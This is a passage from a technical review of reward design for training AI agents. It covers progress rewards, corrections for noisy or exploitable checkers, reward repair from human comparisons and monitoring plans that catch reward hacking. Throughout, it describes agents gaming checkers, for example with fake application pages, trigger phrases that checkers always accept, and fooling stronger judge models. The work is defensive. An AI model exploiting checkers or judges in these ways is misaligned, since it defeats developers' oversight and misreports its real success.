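WebShop had 100 test tasks, so a gap of over 20 points is unlikely to be due to chance. The 12-point gap in TextCraft, which had 97 tasks, could more easily be due to chance. The promise model also used a simpler labelling method, so the table alone doesn't isolate the effect of the added penalty, but performance was lower in a separate test without the penalty.

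AgentPRM gave steadier improvement than the other reward models when used as a reward for training on BabyAI and TextCraft. But the guarantee applies to exact chances of success under a given policy, and training changes that policy. A learned estimate of future success can keep rising while real success falls, as happened in Choudhury's games.

### Progress read from a trained model and its reference

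Oh, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Neglected Free Lunch from Post-training*, obtain step scores without training a reward model. They compare a language model after reinforcement learning with its reference, the version from which training started. If training maximised reward minus β times the KL divergence from the reference policy $\pi_{\text{ref}}$, the best possible policy is

$$\pi^*(a\mid s) = \pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)}{\beta}\right)$$

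Taking logarithms gives what Oh and colleagues name the progress advantage:

$$\beta\,\log\frac{\pi^*(a\mid s)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(a\mid s)} = Q^*(s,a) - V^*(s)$$

Here $Q^*$ and $V^*$ include the KL penalty. The logarithm is 1.10 if training raised an action's probability from 10 to 30 per cent, and −1.39 if training lowered it from 20 to 5 per cent. The formula also holds in unpredictable environments, because it concerns the choice of action, not the state that follows.

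To test the score, Oh and colleagues had agents make eight attempts at each task in four benchmarks and chose the attempt with the highest score. With Gemma4-4B, average success was 33.1 per cent for a random choice, 38.8 per cent for the highest-scoring attempt and 45.4 per cent for a perfect choice. With Qwen3.5-9B, the three figures were 54.7, 62.1 and 67.5 per cent. Choosing with the best of three trained reward models was almost no better than choosing at random.

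The score also helped to predict whether an attempt had succeeded. On airline tasks from τ²-bench, its area under the ROC curve was between 0.72 and 0.87 for four models. On retail tasks it was between 0.66 and 0.72. Claude Sonnet 4.6, used as a judge, did clearly better on the retail tasks for three of the four models, at 0.85 to 0.90. The score's results are somewhat optimistic because Oh and colleagues chose the best way of combining token scores for each application, but they report that a single fixed method still outperformed the alternatives.

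The exact formula holds only if the trained model has reached the optimum, which outsiders can hardly verify. Many developers also train with clipping and without an explicit KL penalty. Oh and colleagues show that clipping keeps the KL divergence small if the probability ratio between the trained model and the reference stays close to 1. But a small divergence doesn't mean that the model is optimal, and many small updates can add up to a large change.

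How well the score works also depends on the reference model. In a controlled experiment on the puzzle game Sokoban, using the score to select attempts yielded a successful one for all 64 starting positions when the true reference was used. When an earlier base model was used instead, the score improved on random choice by only 4.1 percentage points. Developers of open models often don't publish the intermediate version that would be the right reference.

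A more basic weakness is that the score reflects whatever reward the developers used for training. If that reward favoured shortcuts, the trained model is more likely to take them, so they receive a high progress advantage. The experiments used the score to select and assess attempts, so they don't show the effect of using it as a reward.

### Rewarding only new highs

A simple way to stop an agent from collecting the same bonus repeatedly is to reward it only when estimated progress exceeds its previous maximum. Yong, Sheng and colleagues (2026), in *Generalizable Dense Reward for Long-Horizon Robotic Tasks*, use this rule in VLLR, a method for household robots in simulation. Claude 3.7 Sonnet divides the task into subgoals, and the vision-language model Nova Pro estimates progress from the robot's two most recent camera views. If $p_t$ is the estimate and $\hat p_t$ the highest one so far,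 the reward is

$$\hat p_{t+1} - \hat p_t, \qquad \hat p_{t+1} = \max(\hat p_t,\, p_{t+1})$$

Going back and forth earns nothing after the first pass. But the rule doesn't penalise lost progress, and one falsely high progress estimate can block all later rewards. In the example below, the model mistakes another object for the target at the third moment.

| Moment | True progress | Estimate | Change in estimate | New highs | New highs after filtering |
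|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.2 | 0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 | +0.2 |
| 2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.9 | +0.7 | +0.7 | 0 |
| 4 | 0.4 | 0.4 | −0.5 | 0 | +0.2 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 6 | 0.6 | 0.6 | +0.2 | 0 | +0.2 |

When the reward equals each change in the estimate, a negative reward at the next moment cancels most of the false reward, and the later advance is still rewarded. Under the running maximum, the robot keeps the 0.7 and gets nothing for its real progress afterwards. Yong and colleagues therefore compare each estimate with the median of its neighbours once the attempt is over, and discard it if it is too far above that median. The last column assumes a window of two moments on each side and a threshold of 0.25. The filter removes isolated peaks, but it misses a mistake that lasts for more than about half the window, because the mistake raises the median too.

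VLLR limits the damage from such errors by using the progress reward only for the first 200,000 steps of training, out of 20 or 50 million. During those steps, the progress reward is used to train the value function, the network that predicts future reward. The robot's policy then trains without the progress reward. This resembles the equivalence that Wiewiora proved, since a poor progress estimate mostly gives training a bad start. However, Wiewiora's proof does not cover VLLR, which uses a different kind of learning algorithm.

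The policy's later reward combines task success with self-certainty, a measure of how strongly the policy favours some actions over others. Across six kinds of task, VLLR succeeded 1.1 to 10.4 percentage points more often than an earlier method that rewarded only success. Yong and colleagues also tested the parts separately in three of these tasks. Training the value function on progress, without the self-certainty reward, added 2.1 to 9.3 points, and self-certainty alone added 1.7 to 10.0. In each task, the combination was only slightly better than the stronger part alone.

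Self-certainty is not a potential-based bonus, so it can change the best policy. Suppose the robot gives one of its 20 actions a probability of 90.5 per cent and the others 0.5 per cent each. The published formula and weights yield a reward of about 0.2 per step, compared with 10 for completing the task. Without discounting or other scaling, 49 such steps would earn as much as completing the task. The robots in the experiments mostly finished their tasks faster, so they don't seem to have delayed finishing to collect more of this reward. However, Yong and colleagues found that too large a weight on self-certainty made training collapse.

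## Repairing the signal and keeping it valid during use

Most faulty signals have at least one of six faults, and each calls for a different repair.

| Fault | First remedy | What can still go wrong |
|---|---|---|
| It rejects good work | A second checker for rejected attempts, or corrected reference answers | The second checker accepts bad work |
| It accepts bad work | New tests that the bad work fails and independent correct solutions pass | The agent finds a fault that nobody tested for |
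| It gives every attempt the same score | Partial credit, or tasks that the agent sometimes passes | Partial credit changes the objective |
| The agent can write to it | A grader and test files outside the agent's reach | The agent can still aim at tests that it can read |
| It lacks context | The history of the attempt, or the current step | The software identifies the wrong step |
| It depends on evidence the evaluator cannot see | An outside measurement, such as a speed test | The measurement leaves out part of the goal |

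A developer can harden the agent's environment or add an outside evaluator by changing the surrounding software, and can confirm directly that these changes work. The checker's wrong verdicts are harder to fix, because recognising all of them would already require a better checker.

### A second opinion on rejected work

In *TinyV*, Xu, Li and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter language model to recognise correct mathematics answers that a rule-based checker had rejected. The model checks only the answers that the rules reject. Early in training, the rules rejected every response to 50 per cent of the problems, while larger language models rejected every response to only 35 per cent. The difference is 15 per cent of the problems, which the agent had solved at least once but learned nothing from, because every attempt received a reward of 0.

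The table shows the accuracy of two models after training with the rules alone and with the second checker.

| Benchmark | Qwen2.5-7B, rules | With TinyV | Qwen2.5-Math-7B, rules | With TinyV |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HardVerify-Math | 58.6 | 68.7 | 62.7 | 69.1 |
| MATH | 72.4 | 73.4 | 79.8 | 80.8 |
| AMC | 44.6 | 43.4 | 48.2 | 53.0 |
| Olympiad | 31.7 | 32.4 | 38.0 | 37.0 |

The average gain is 2.6 points for the first model and 2.8 for the second, but without HardVerify-Math the gains fall to 0.2 and 1.6. Xu and colleagues chose the questions for both that benchmark and training because their answers are hard for rules to check. The second checker therefore helped most where the fault was common. The other three benchmarks may understate its effect, because the same rule-based checker graded the answers.

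A second checker of this kind can only turn rejections into acceptances, so it lowers the false-negative rate and may raise the false-positive rate. For example, suppose the rules reject 10 per cent of correct answers and accept no wrong ones, and the second checker accepts 90 per cent of the correct answers the rules rejected and 5 per cent of the wrong ones. The false-negative rate falls to 1 per cent, the false-positive rate rises to 5 per cent, and Youden's J improves from 0.90 to 0.94. But if only 5 per cent of all answers are correct, the share of accepted answers that are correct falls from 100 to 51 per cent. An agent may also be able to exploit the new false positives, which is much more dangerous than rejecting a correct answer for its unusual format.

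Cai, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a less favourable result in *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers*. They used TinyV to recheck rejected answers when training four models. Average accuracy over six benchmarks was 1.5 to 1.8 points lower than with the rules alone for three of the models, and 0.4 points higher for the fourth. The training questions may explain this. They came from DeepScaleR, a collection that Xu and colleagues describe as easy to check, so TinyV may have had few wrong rejections to repair, which would make its own mistakes matter more.

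More accurate checkers have brought similarly small gains. According to Gupta and Joshi, the answer checker xVerify classified answers far more accurately than the rule-based Math-Verify, but using it as the reward improved the trained model by only 0.8 points. A hybrid of rules and a model added 2.3 points. One reason may be that agents learn during training to avoid formats that a checker rejects, which removes much of the advantage of recognising those formats. Accuracy also combines false positives and false negatives, although false positives usually do more harm in training.

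The equivalent repair for false positives is to retrain a judge model on the inputs it wrongly accepted. Li, Wu and Liu, whose work Gupta and Joshi summarise, did this for a judge that had caused training runs to collapse. Averaged over ten runs, false positives fell from 655 to 42, and across two datasets the repair prevented all eight collapses that false positives had caused. But a new search still found inputs that the retrained judges accepted 8.75 to 31 per cent of the time.

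When every attempt in a group fails, a less reliable signal can be useful as a last resort. Gupta and Joshi report that *VeriGate* uses a process reward model only for such groups, and that this avoided the reward hacking seen when that model supplied the whole reward.

### Correcting for known error rates

If a checker's errors are random and the developer knows how often they occur, a formula can make its rewards correct on average without identifying any individual error. Cai and colleagues and El Mansouri, Izzati and colleagues (2025), in *Noise-corrected GRPO*, both replace the checker's reward $r$ with

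$$\hat r = \frac{r - \alpha}{J}$$

where $\alpha$ is the false-positive rate. With a false-positive rate of 20 per cent and a false-negative rate of 10 per cent, J is 0.7. An accepted attempt then gets 0.8/0.7 = 8/7, or about 1.14, and a rejected one gets −0.2/0.7 = −2/7, or about −0.29. The averages are

$$\text{success: } 0.9 \times \tfrac{8}{7} - 0.1 \times \tfrac{2}{7} = 1, \qquad \text{failure: } 0.2 \times \tfrac{8}{7} - 0.8 \times \tfrac{2}{7} = 0$$

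GRPO would cancel this correction, because adding a constant to all rewards or multiplying them by a positive constant doesn't change its advantages. Cai and colleagues therefore divide by a fixed scale instead of the group's standard deviation. El Mansouri and colleagues either skip the division or divide by an estimate of the true reward's standard deviation.

Even then, subtracting the group's mean leaves $(r_i - \mathrm{mean}(r))/J$, so the correction only multiplies the learning signal by 1/J. This compensates for the signal lost to random errors, which matters when a fixed KL penalty pulls the policy back towards its starting point. A larger weight on the reward would have the same effect. The correction also becomes less stable as the checker gets worse, because when J is 0.1, one wrong verdict changes the corrected reward by 10.

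Cai and colleagues' second method, the forward correction, needs only the false-negative rate β. It gives accepted attempts a weight of β and rejected ones a weight of β − 1, which are 0.1 and −0.9 in the example. The average weight is then 0 for successes (0.9 × 0.1 − 0.1 × 0.9) and −0.7 for failures (0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.9). Training therefore makes failures less likely and, on average, neither reinforces nor discourages successes. To estimate β during training, Cai and colleagues send a random sample of rejected answers to TinyV.

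With real checker errors, this method scored 1.4 to 2.4 points higher than the rules alone across the four models. The theory does not fully explain the gain. The weights differ from the original rewards only by a constant, and Cai and colleagues acknowledge that a constant does not change the average update before clipping and other adjustments. The gain may therefore come from dropping GRPO's normalisation or from interactions with clipping.

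El Mansouri and colleagues estimated the error rates of reward models in advance. They set aside 20 per cent of the training examples, changed the numbers in half of the correct answers to make them wrong, and counted the reward model's errors. On GSM8K, a set of school maths problems, correcting for these error rates raised the accuracy of a small Llama model trained with AceMath-7B-RM from 52.5 to 59.2 per cent. Gains on programming tasks were 0.1 and 1.5 points. The estimated rates may not hold for the agent's own mistakes, which can look more convincing than a correct solution with altered numbers.

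One of their comparisons also indicates how much results vary for reasons other than the correction. They tested a version of GRPO that corrects the rewards and then divides by the standard deviation of the corrected rewards. By their own argument, this gives the same advantages as no correction. Yet for one reward model, accuracy was 72.8 per cent with this version and 76.5 per cent without correction. For another, it was 73.1 and 72.4 per cent. They conclude that correcting the mean alone does harm, but chance or software details are a more likely cause. The full correction gained 2.7 and 2.8 points in the same two comparisons, less than the 3.7-point difference for the first reward model.

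### Errors that depend on the answer

The formulas assume that every failed attempt is equally likely to be accepted. Suppose instead that the 20 per cent false-positive rate arises because the checker always accepts attempts containing a certain phrase, which appears in a fifth of the failures. The average corrected reward for failures is still 0, but a failure with the phrase gets 1.14 and any other failure gets −0.29. A failure with the phrase therefore gets more than a real success, which gets 1.00 on average.

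A milder kind of dependence did less harm. In one of Cai and colleagues' experiments, the checker rejected 5 per cent of correct answers in some formats and 45 per cent in others. Accuracy fell from 20.3 per cent before training to 17.6 per cent after training on the uncorrected rewards, but rose to 31.2 and 31.9 per cent with the two corrections. However, false positives occurred at the same rate in every format, so the agent had no exploit to learn. According to Gupta and Joshi, nobody has tested either correction against an exploitable false positive.

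The corrections failed against wrong reference answers. *Noisy Data is Destructive to Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (Zhu and Kang, 2026) replaced half of the reference answers in a training set with a model's own mistakes. Five variants of GRPO, including the forward correction, did about as well as ordinary GRPO, and all scored more than 3 points below training on correct answers. A wrong reference answer always rewards the same wrong answer to the same question, so an average error rate doesn't describe the problem.

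Correcting the answers themselves did improve accuracy. Zhu and Kang took 600 examples from BIRD, a dataset of questions with matching database queries. One person proposed corrections and a second verified them, which changed 372 examples. Across five models, training on the original examples gave 5 to 12 per cent lower accuracy than training on the corrected ones.

### Repairing a reward function from comparisons

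A hand-written reward function may be right about most behaviour and badly wrong about a few actions. Hatgis-Kessell, Bhamidipaty and Brunskill (2025), in *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking*, keep the original function and learn a correction to add to it. Their method, Preference-Based Reward Repair, repeats four steps:

1. Train a policy on the current reward.
2. Record attempts by this policy and by a reference policy, such as an older one that behaves acceptably.
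3. Ask a person which attempt in each pair is better.
4. Fit the correction to all comparisons collected so far.

The fit has three parts. The first makes the corrected reward agree with the comparisons, under the usual assumption that a person prefers attempt 1 to attempt 2 with probability $\sigma(R_1 - R_2)$, where $R_1$ and $R_2$ are the attempts' total rewards and $\sigma(x) = 1/(1+e^{-x})$. The second keeps the correction small on pairs that the original reward ranked correctly. The third keeps the correction small on the better attempt in pairs that the original reward ranked wrongly, so most of the change falls on the worse attempt.

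Suppose an application full of fake pages has a reward of 8 and one with five working features has a reward of 5. The formula gives a 5 per cent probability that a person prefers the working application. Either raising its reward by 5 or lowering the other's by 5 would bring this probability to 88 per cent. The method favours lowering the reward for fake pages, because most known cases of reward hacking involve rewards that are too high for bad behaviour. This preference is a mistake when the original reward is too low for good behaviour, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues weaken the last two parts of the fit over time.

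A variant of the method provably has the same total shortfall from the best policy, up to a constant factor, as an earlier method that learns from preferences alone. The proof requires a finite environment and a true return that is a weighted sum of known features. It shows that starting from a bad reward does no lasting harm, but it doesn't show that doing so saves comparisons. The evidence for savings comes from simulated benchmarks, where the method matched or beat the alternatives with substantially fewer comparisons. A program generated these comparisons from the true reward, using the same probability formula that the method assumes. Real people may be inconsistent in ways this formula doesn't capture, and they may miss a well-hidden trick.

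### Training against every plausible true reward

Liu, Sun and Zheng (2026), in *Robust Optimization for Mitigating Reward Hacking with Correlated Proxies*, leave the proxy as it is and change what the agent maximises. Like Laidlaw and colleagues, they assume that the proxy has a correlation of $r$ with the true reward on the behaviour of a base policy. Many reward functions satisfy this condition, and the agent maximises its return under the worst of them. That worst case guarantees

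$$\Delta_{\text{true}} \ge r\,\Delta_{\text{proxy}} - \sqrt{1-r^2}\,\sqrt{\chi^2 - \Delta_{\text{proxy}}^2}$$

Δ and χ² mean the same as in Laidlaw and colleagues' bound. The main difference is the subtraction under the square root, which removes the part of the change in behaviour that raised the proxy. The true reward partly follows the proxy in that part, so only the rest of the change is a risk.

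Suppose $r$ is 0.8 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation. If χ² is 1, the new bound guarantees an improvement of 0.8, compared with 0.5 under the older bound. If χ² is 4, the two bounds are almost the same, at −0.24 and −0.25. The new bound is therefore most useful when behaviour has changed little.

Across five simulated environments, the method had better worst-case returns than Laidlaw and colleagues' method. Because the new method was designed to maximise worst-case return, its higher average reward and lower variance over a range of correlations are more informative than that result. In a second version, the true reward is a weighted sum of known features, and the worst-case weights show which aspects of the goal the policy is most likely to neglect.

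The guarantee depends on knowing $r$. If χ² is 2 and the proxy has improved by one standard deviation, a correlation of 0.8 guarantees that the true reward has risen by at least 0.2. If the correlation is actually 0.4, the true reward may have fallen by as much as 0.52. Like the older bound, this one gives no guarantee once the agent does something the base policy never did.

### Self-generated rewards and occasional outside checks

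When no reference answers exist, an agent can generate its own reward by answering the same question many times and rewarding the attempts that give the most common answer. Early in training, most of these rewards can be right even when the most common answer is usually wrong. Gupta and Joshi report a study in which the most common answer was right for only 37 per cent of questions at the start of training, but 92 per cent of the rewards were right. For example, if 4 of 16 attempts share one wrong answer and the other 12 each give a different wrong answer, the method correctly gives those 12 a reward of 0, and only 4 rewards are wrong.

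Training then removes this protection, because it makes the attempts more alike. Once 15 of the 16 attempts give the same wrong answer, 15 rewards are wrong. *How Far Can Unsupervised RLVR Scale LLM Training?* (He et al.) studied several such rewards on full-sized training sets. According to Gupta and Joshi, all of these rewards eventually collapsed, by about 1,000 steps even in the most stable settings. In one run, the share of correct rewards fell from about 80 to 48 per cent within 260 steps while the reward kept rising.

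A few outside checks can prevent this. In *JURY-RL*, a proof in the formal language Lean determines whether the most common answer among the attempts can earn a reward. Gupta and Joshi report that for three models this method matched training on correct reference answers, with averages over nine benchmarks of 35.40 and 35.56 per cent in one case. Translating answers into formal statements still introduces errors, and about 15 per cent of the answers the pipeline accepts are wrong.

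Where no proof is possible, the choice of what to check matters. In another study in the survey, correct labels for 20 per cent of the problems prevented collapse when the method chose which problems to label, but not when it picked them at random. Random checks are better for measuring errors, so a project may need both kinds.

### Monitoring a training run

A judge's error rate measured before training can soon be out of date. Gupta and Joshi describe an experiment in which judges scored medical answers against a list of criteria. As training continued, the share of newly credited criteria that the answers did not meet rose from 39 to 65 per cent with a weak judge, but showed no such trend with a strong one.

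The developer therefore needs a trusted measure that is not part of the reward. It should also work differently from the reward, since a larger judge model may have the same weaknesses as a smaller one. According to Gupta and Joshi's summary of *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, policies trained against one judge also learned to fool the better judge that was meant to reveal the problem.

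A monitoring plan has five parts, and the developer should write down the first two before training starts:

1. Choose the trusted measure, the number of attempts per check and the time between checks.
2. Choose the gap between reward and trusted measure that will pause the run.
3. At each check, draw a random sample of accepted attempts and another of rejected ones from the current agent's training attempts.
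4. Estimate the true success rate and both error rates, weighting each sample by its share of all attempts.
5. Plot the reward and the true success rate on the same chart, with intervals.

In the ten-feature job, the hidden suite can no longer be the trusted measure once it supplies the reward, so the developers have testers try finished applications without seeing the suite's verdicts. To keep the arithmetic simple, the suite accepts or rejects each attempt as a whole. Every 100 updates, the testers examine 100 accepted and 50 rejected attempts. The run pauses if the whole 95 per cent interval for the gap lies above 5 percentage points.

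| Updates | Accepted by the suite | Failures among 100 accepted | Successes among 50 rejected | True success | Gap in points (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 40% | 4 | 2 | 41% | −1 (−4 to 3) |
| 100 | 55% | 5 | 2 | 54% | 1 (−2 to 4) |
| 200 | 70% | 24 | 1 | 54% | 16 (10 to 22) |

For the last row, the estimate of true success is 0.70 × 0.76 + 0.30 × 0.02 = 0.538. The standard error of the gap is

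$$\sqrt{0.70^2 \times \frac{0.24 \times 0.76}{100} + 0.30^2 \times \frac{0.02 \times 0.98}{50}} \approx 0.030$$

and the approximate interval extends 1.96 times this amount on either side. The run pauses. Between the last two checks, the acceptance rate rose by 15 points while the true success rate did not change. The suite's false-positive rate has risen from about 3 to 36 per cent since the start, and its J has fallen from 0.91 to 0.63.

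The developers should also calculate what the rule can miss. At an acceptance rate of 70 per cent, a true gap of 10 points would trigger the rule only about half the time, because the interval extends about 5 points below the estimate. Four times as many attempts would halve that distance. The testers would need 299 attempts without an error to show with 95 per cent confidence that an error rate is below 1 per cent.

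The plan requires the false positive and false negative rates as well as the gap, because the two kinds of error offset each other in the gap and can hide faults. Automatic detectors can help find suspicious attempts between checks, but they cannot replace the testers. Gupta and Joshi report that comparing ten attempts at once raised a detector's F1 score on artificial coding hacks from 0.45 to 0.63, but that the detector still recognised few hacks that depended on the meaning of the code.

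After a pause, the developers sort the false positives by cause, repair the suite and rescore the stored attempts. They then restart from a saved version of the agent that rarely used the trick, because an agent that has learned a trick may keep using it even when a trusted checker is mixed into training. If they turn the testers' findings into new tests, they need fresh attempts for the next check. They also need fresh attempts if they use the trusted measure to choose the best saved version, because that version's score on the measure will be slightly too high.

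A signal used only to supervise or stop an agent also needs regular checks, because a new model, prompt or parser can change its error rates. Developers should repeat the check after every such change and count the replies that the software cannot parse.

### What to report

Gupta and Joshi found that few studies describe their checkers well enough for others to reproduce the errors. They propose the following list for studies that train language models on automatic rewards.

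| Subject | What to report |
|---|---|
| Checker | Identity, version, answer-extraction settings and coverage; whether it judges answers, steps or criteria; length limits; the separate grader used for evaluation |
| Checker errors | Both error rates, or J and its interval, for the policy's own attempts when training begins and when it ends; the types of error; attacks on judge models; the share of invalid responses |
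| Training | A trusted reward beside the training reward; the final and best saved versions; success over several tries as well as one; variation between runs |
| Evaluation | More than one model family; controls with random and format rewards; benchmarks newer than the model and a test for contamination; results by problem and category |
| Rewards without reference answers | The accuracy of the rewards, not only of the generated labels |
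| Data and release | Audited reference answers; example solutions filtered by the true reward; published verdicts and code |

Good evidence supports two of the less obvious items. Zhu and Kang trained a model on wrong answers. It beat the untrained model when each had one try at a problem, but did up to 6.1 points worse when each had several, because the training had narrowed the range of problems it could solve. Gupta and Joshi report a study of majority-vote rewards in which three models, taken together, lost the ability to solve 21.6 per cent of the problems and gained it for only 0.7 per cent, while average accuracy stayed level or rose.

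The list mainly suits short answers. For agent tasks, developers should add the result of an agent that does nothing and an inventory of everything the scoring code reads that the agent being tested could have changed.

### What the measures cost

| Measure | Cost | Reported benefit |
|---|---|---|
| Second checker for rejected answers (Xu and colleagues) | 6% more time per training step | 2.6 to 2.8 points |
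| Rules, then a model (in Gupta and Joshi) | 25.7% more training time | 2.3 points |
| Forward correction (Cai and colleagues) | A second check of about 10% of rejections | 1.4 to 2.4 points |
| Correction with rates measured in advance (El Mansouri and colleagues) | Correct labels for 20% of the training examples | 0.1 to 6.7 points |
| Repair from comparisons (Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) | Human comparisons and a new training run in each round | Better policies than the original reward gave |
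| Labels for selected problems (in Gupta and Joshi) | Correct labels for 20% of problems | No collapse |
| Monitoring in the ten-feature job | 150 attempts per check, or 25 hours at 10 minutes each | An early warning |

The gains come from different models and benchmarks, so they can't be used to rank the methods. Repairing a signal also takes much less work when a developer knows where the errors are. Gupta and Joshi describe a study of software tests that sometimes reward wrong code. Auditing 16 sample programs per task was enough to predict which test suites would do this, and repairing the 18 worst suites removed about half of the undeserved reward.
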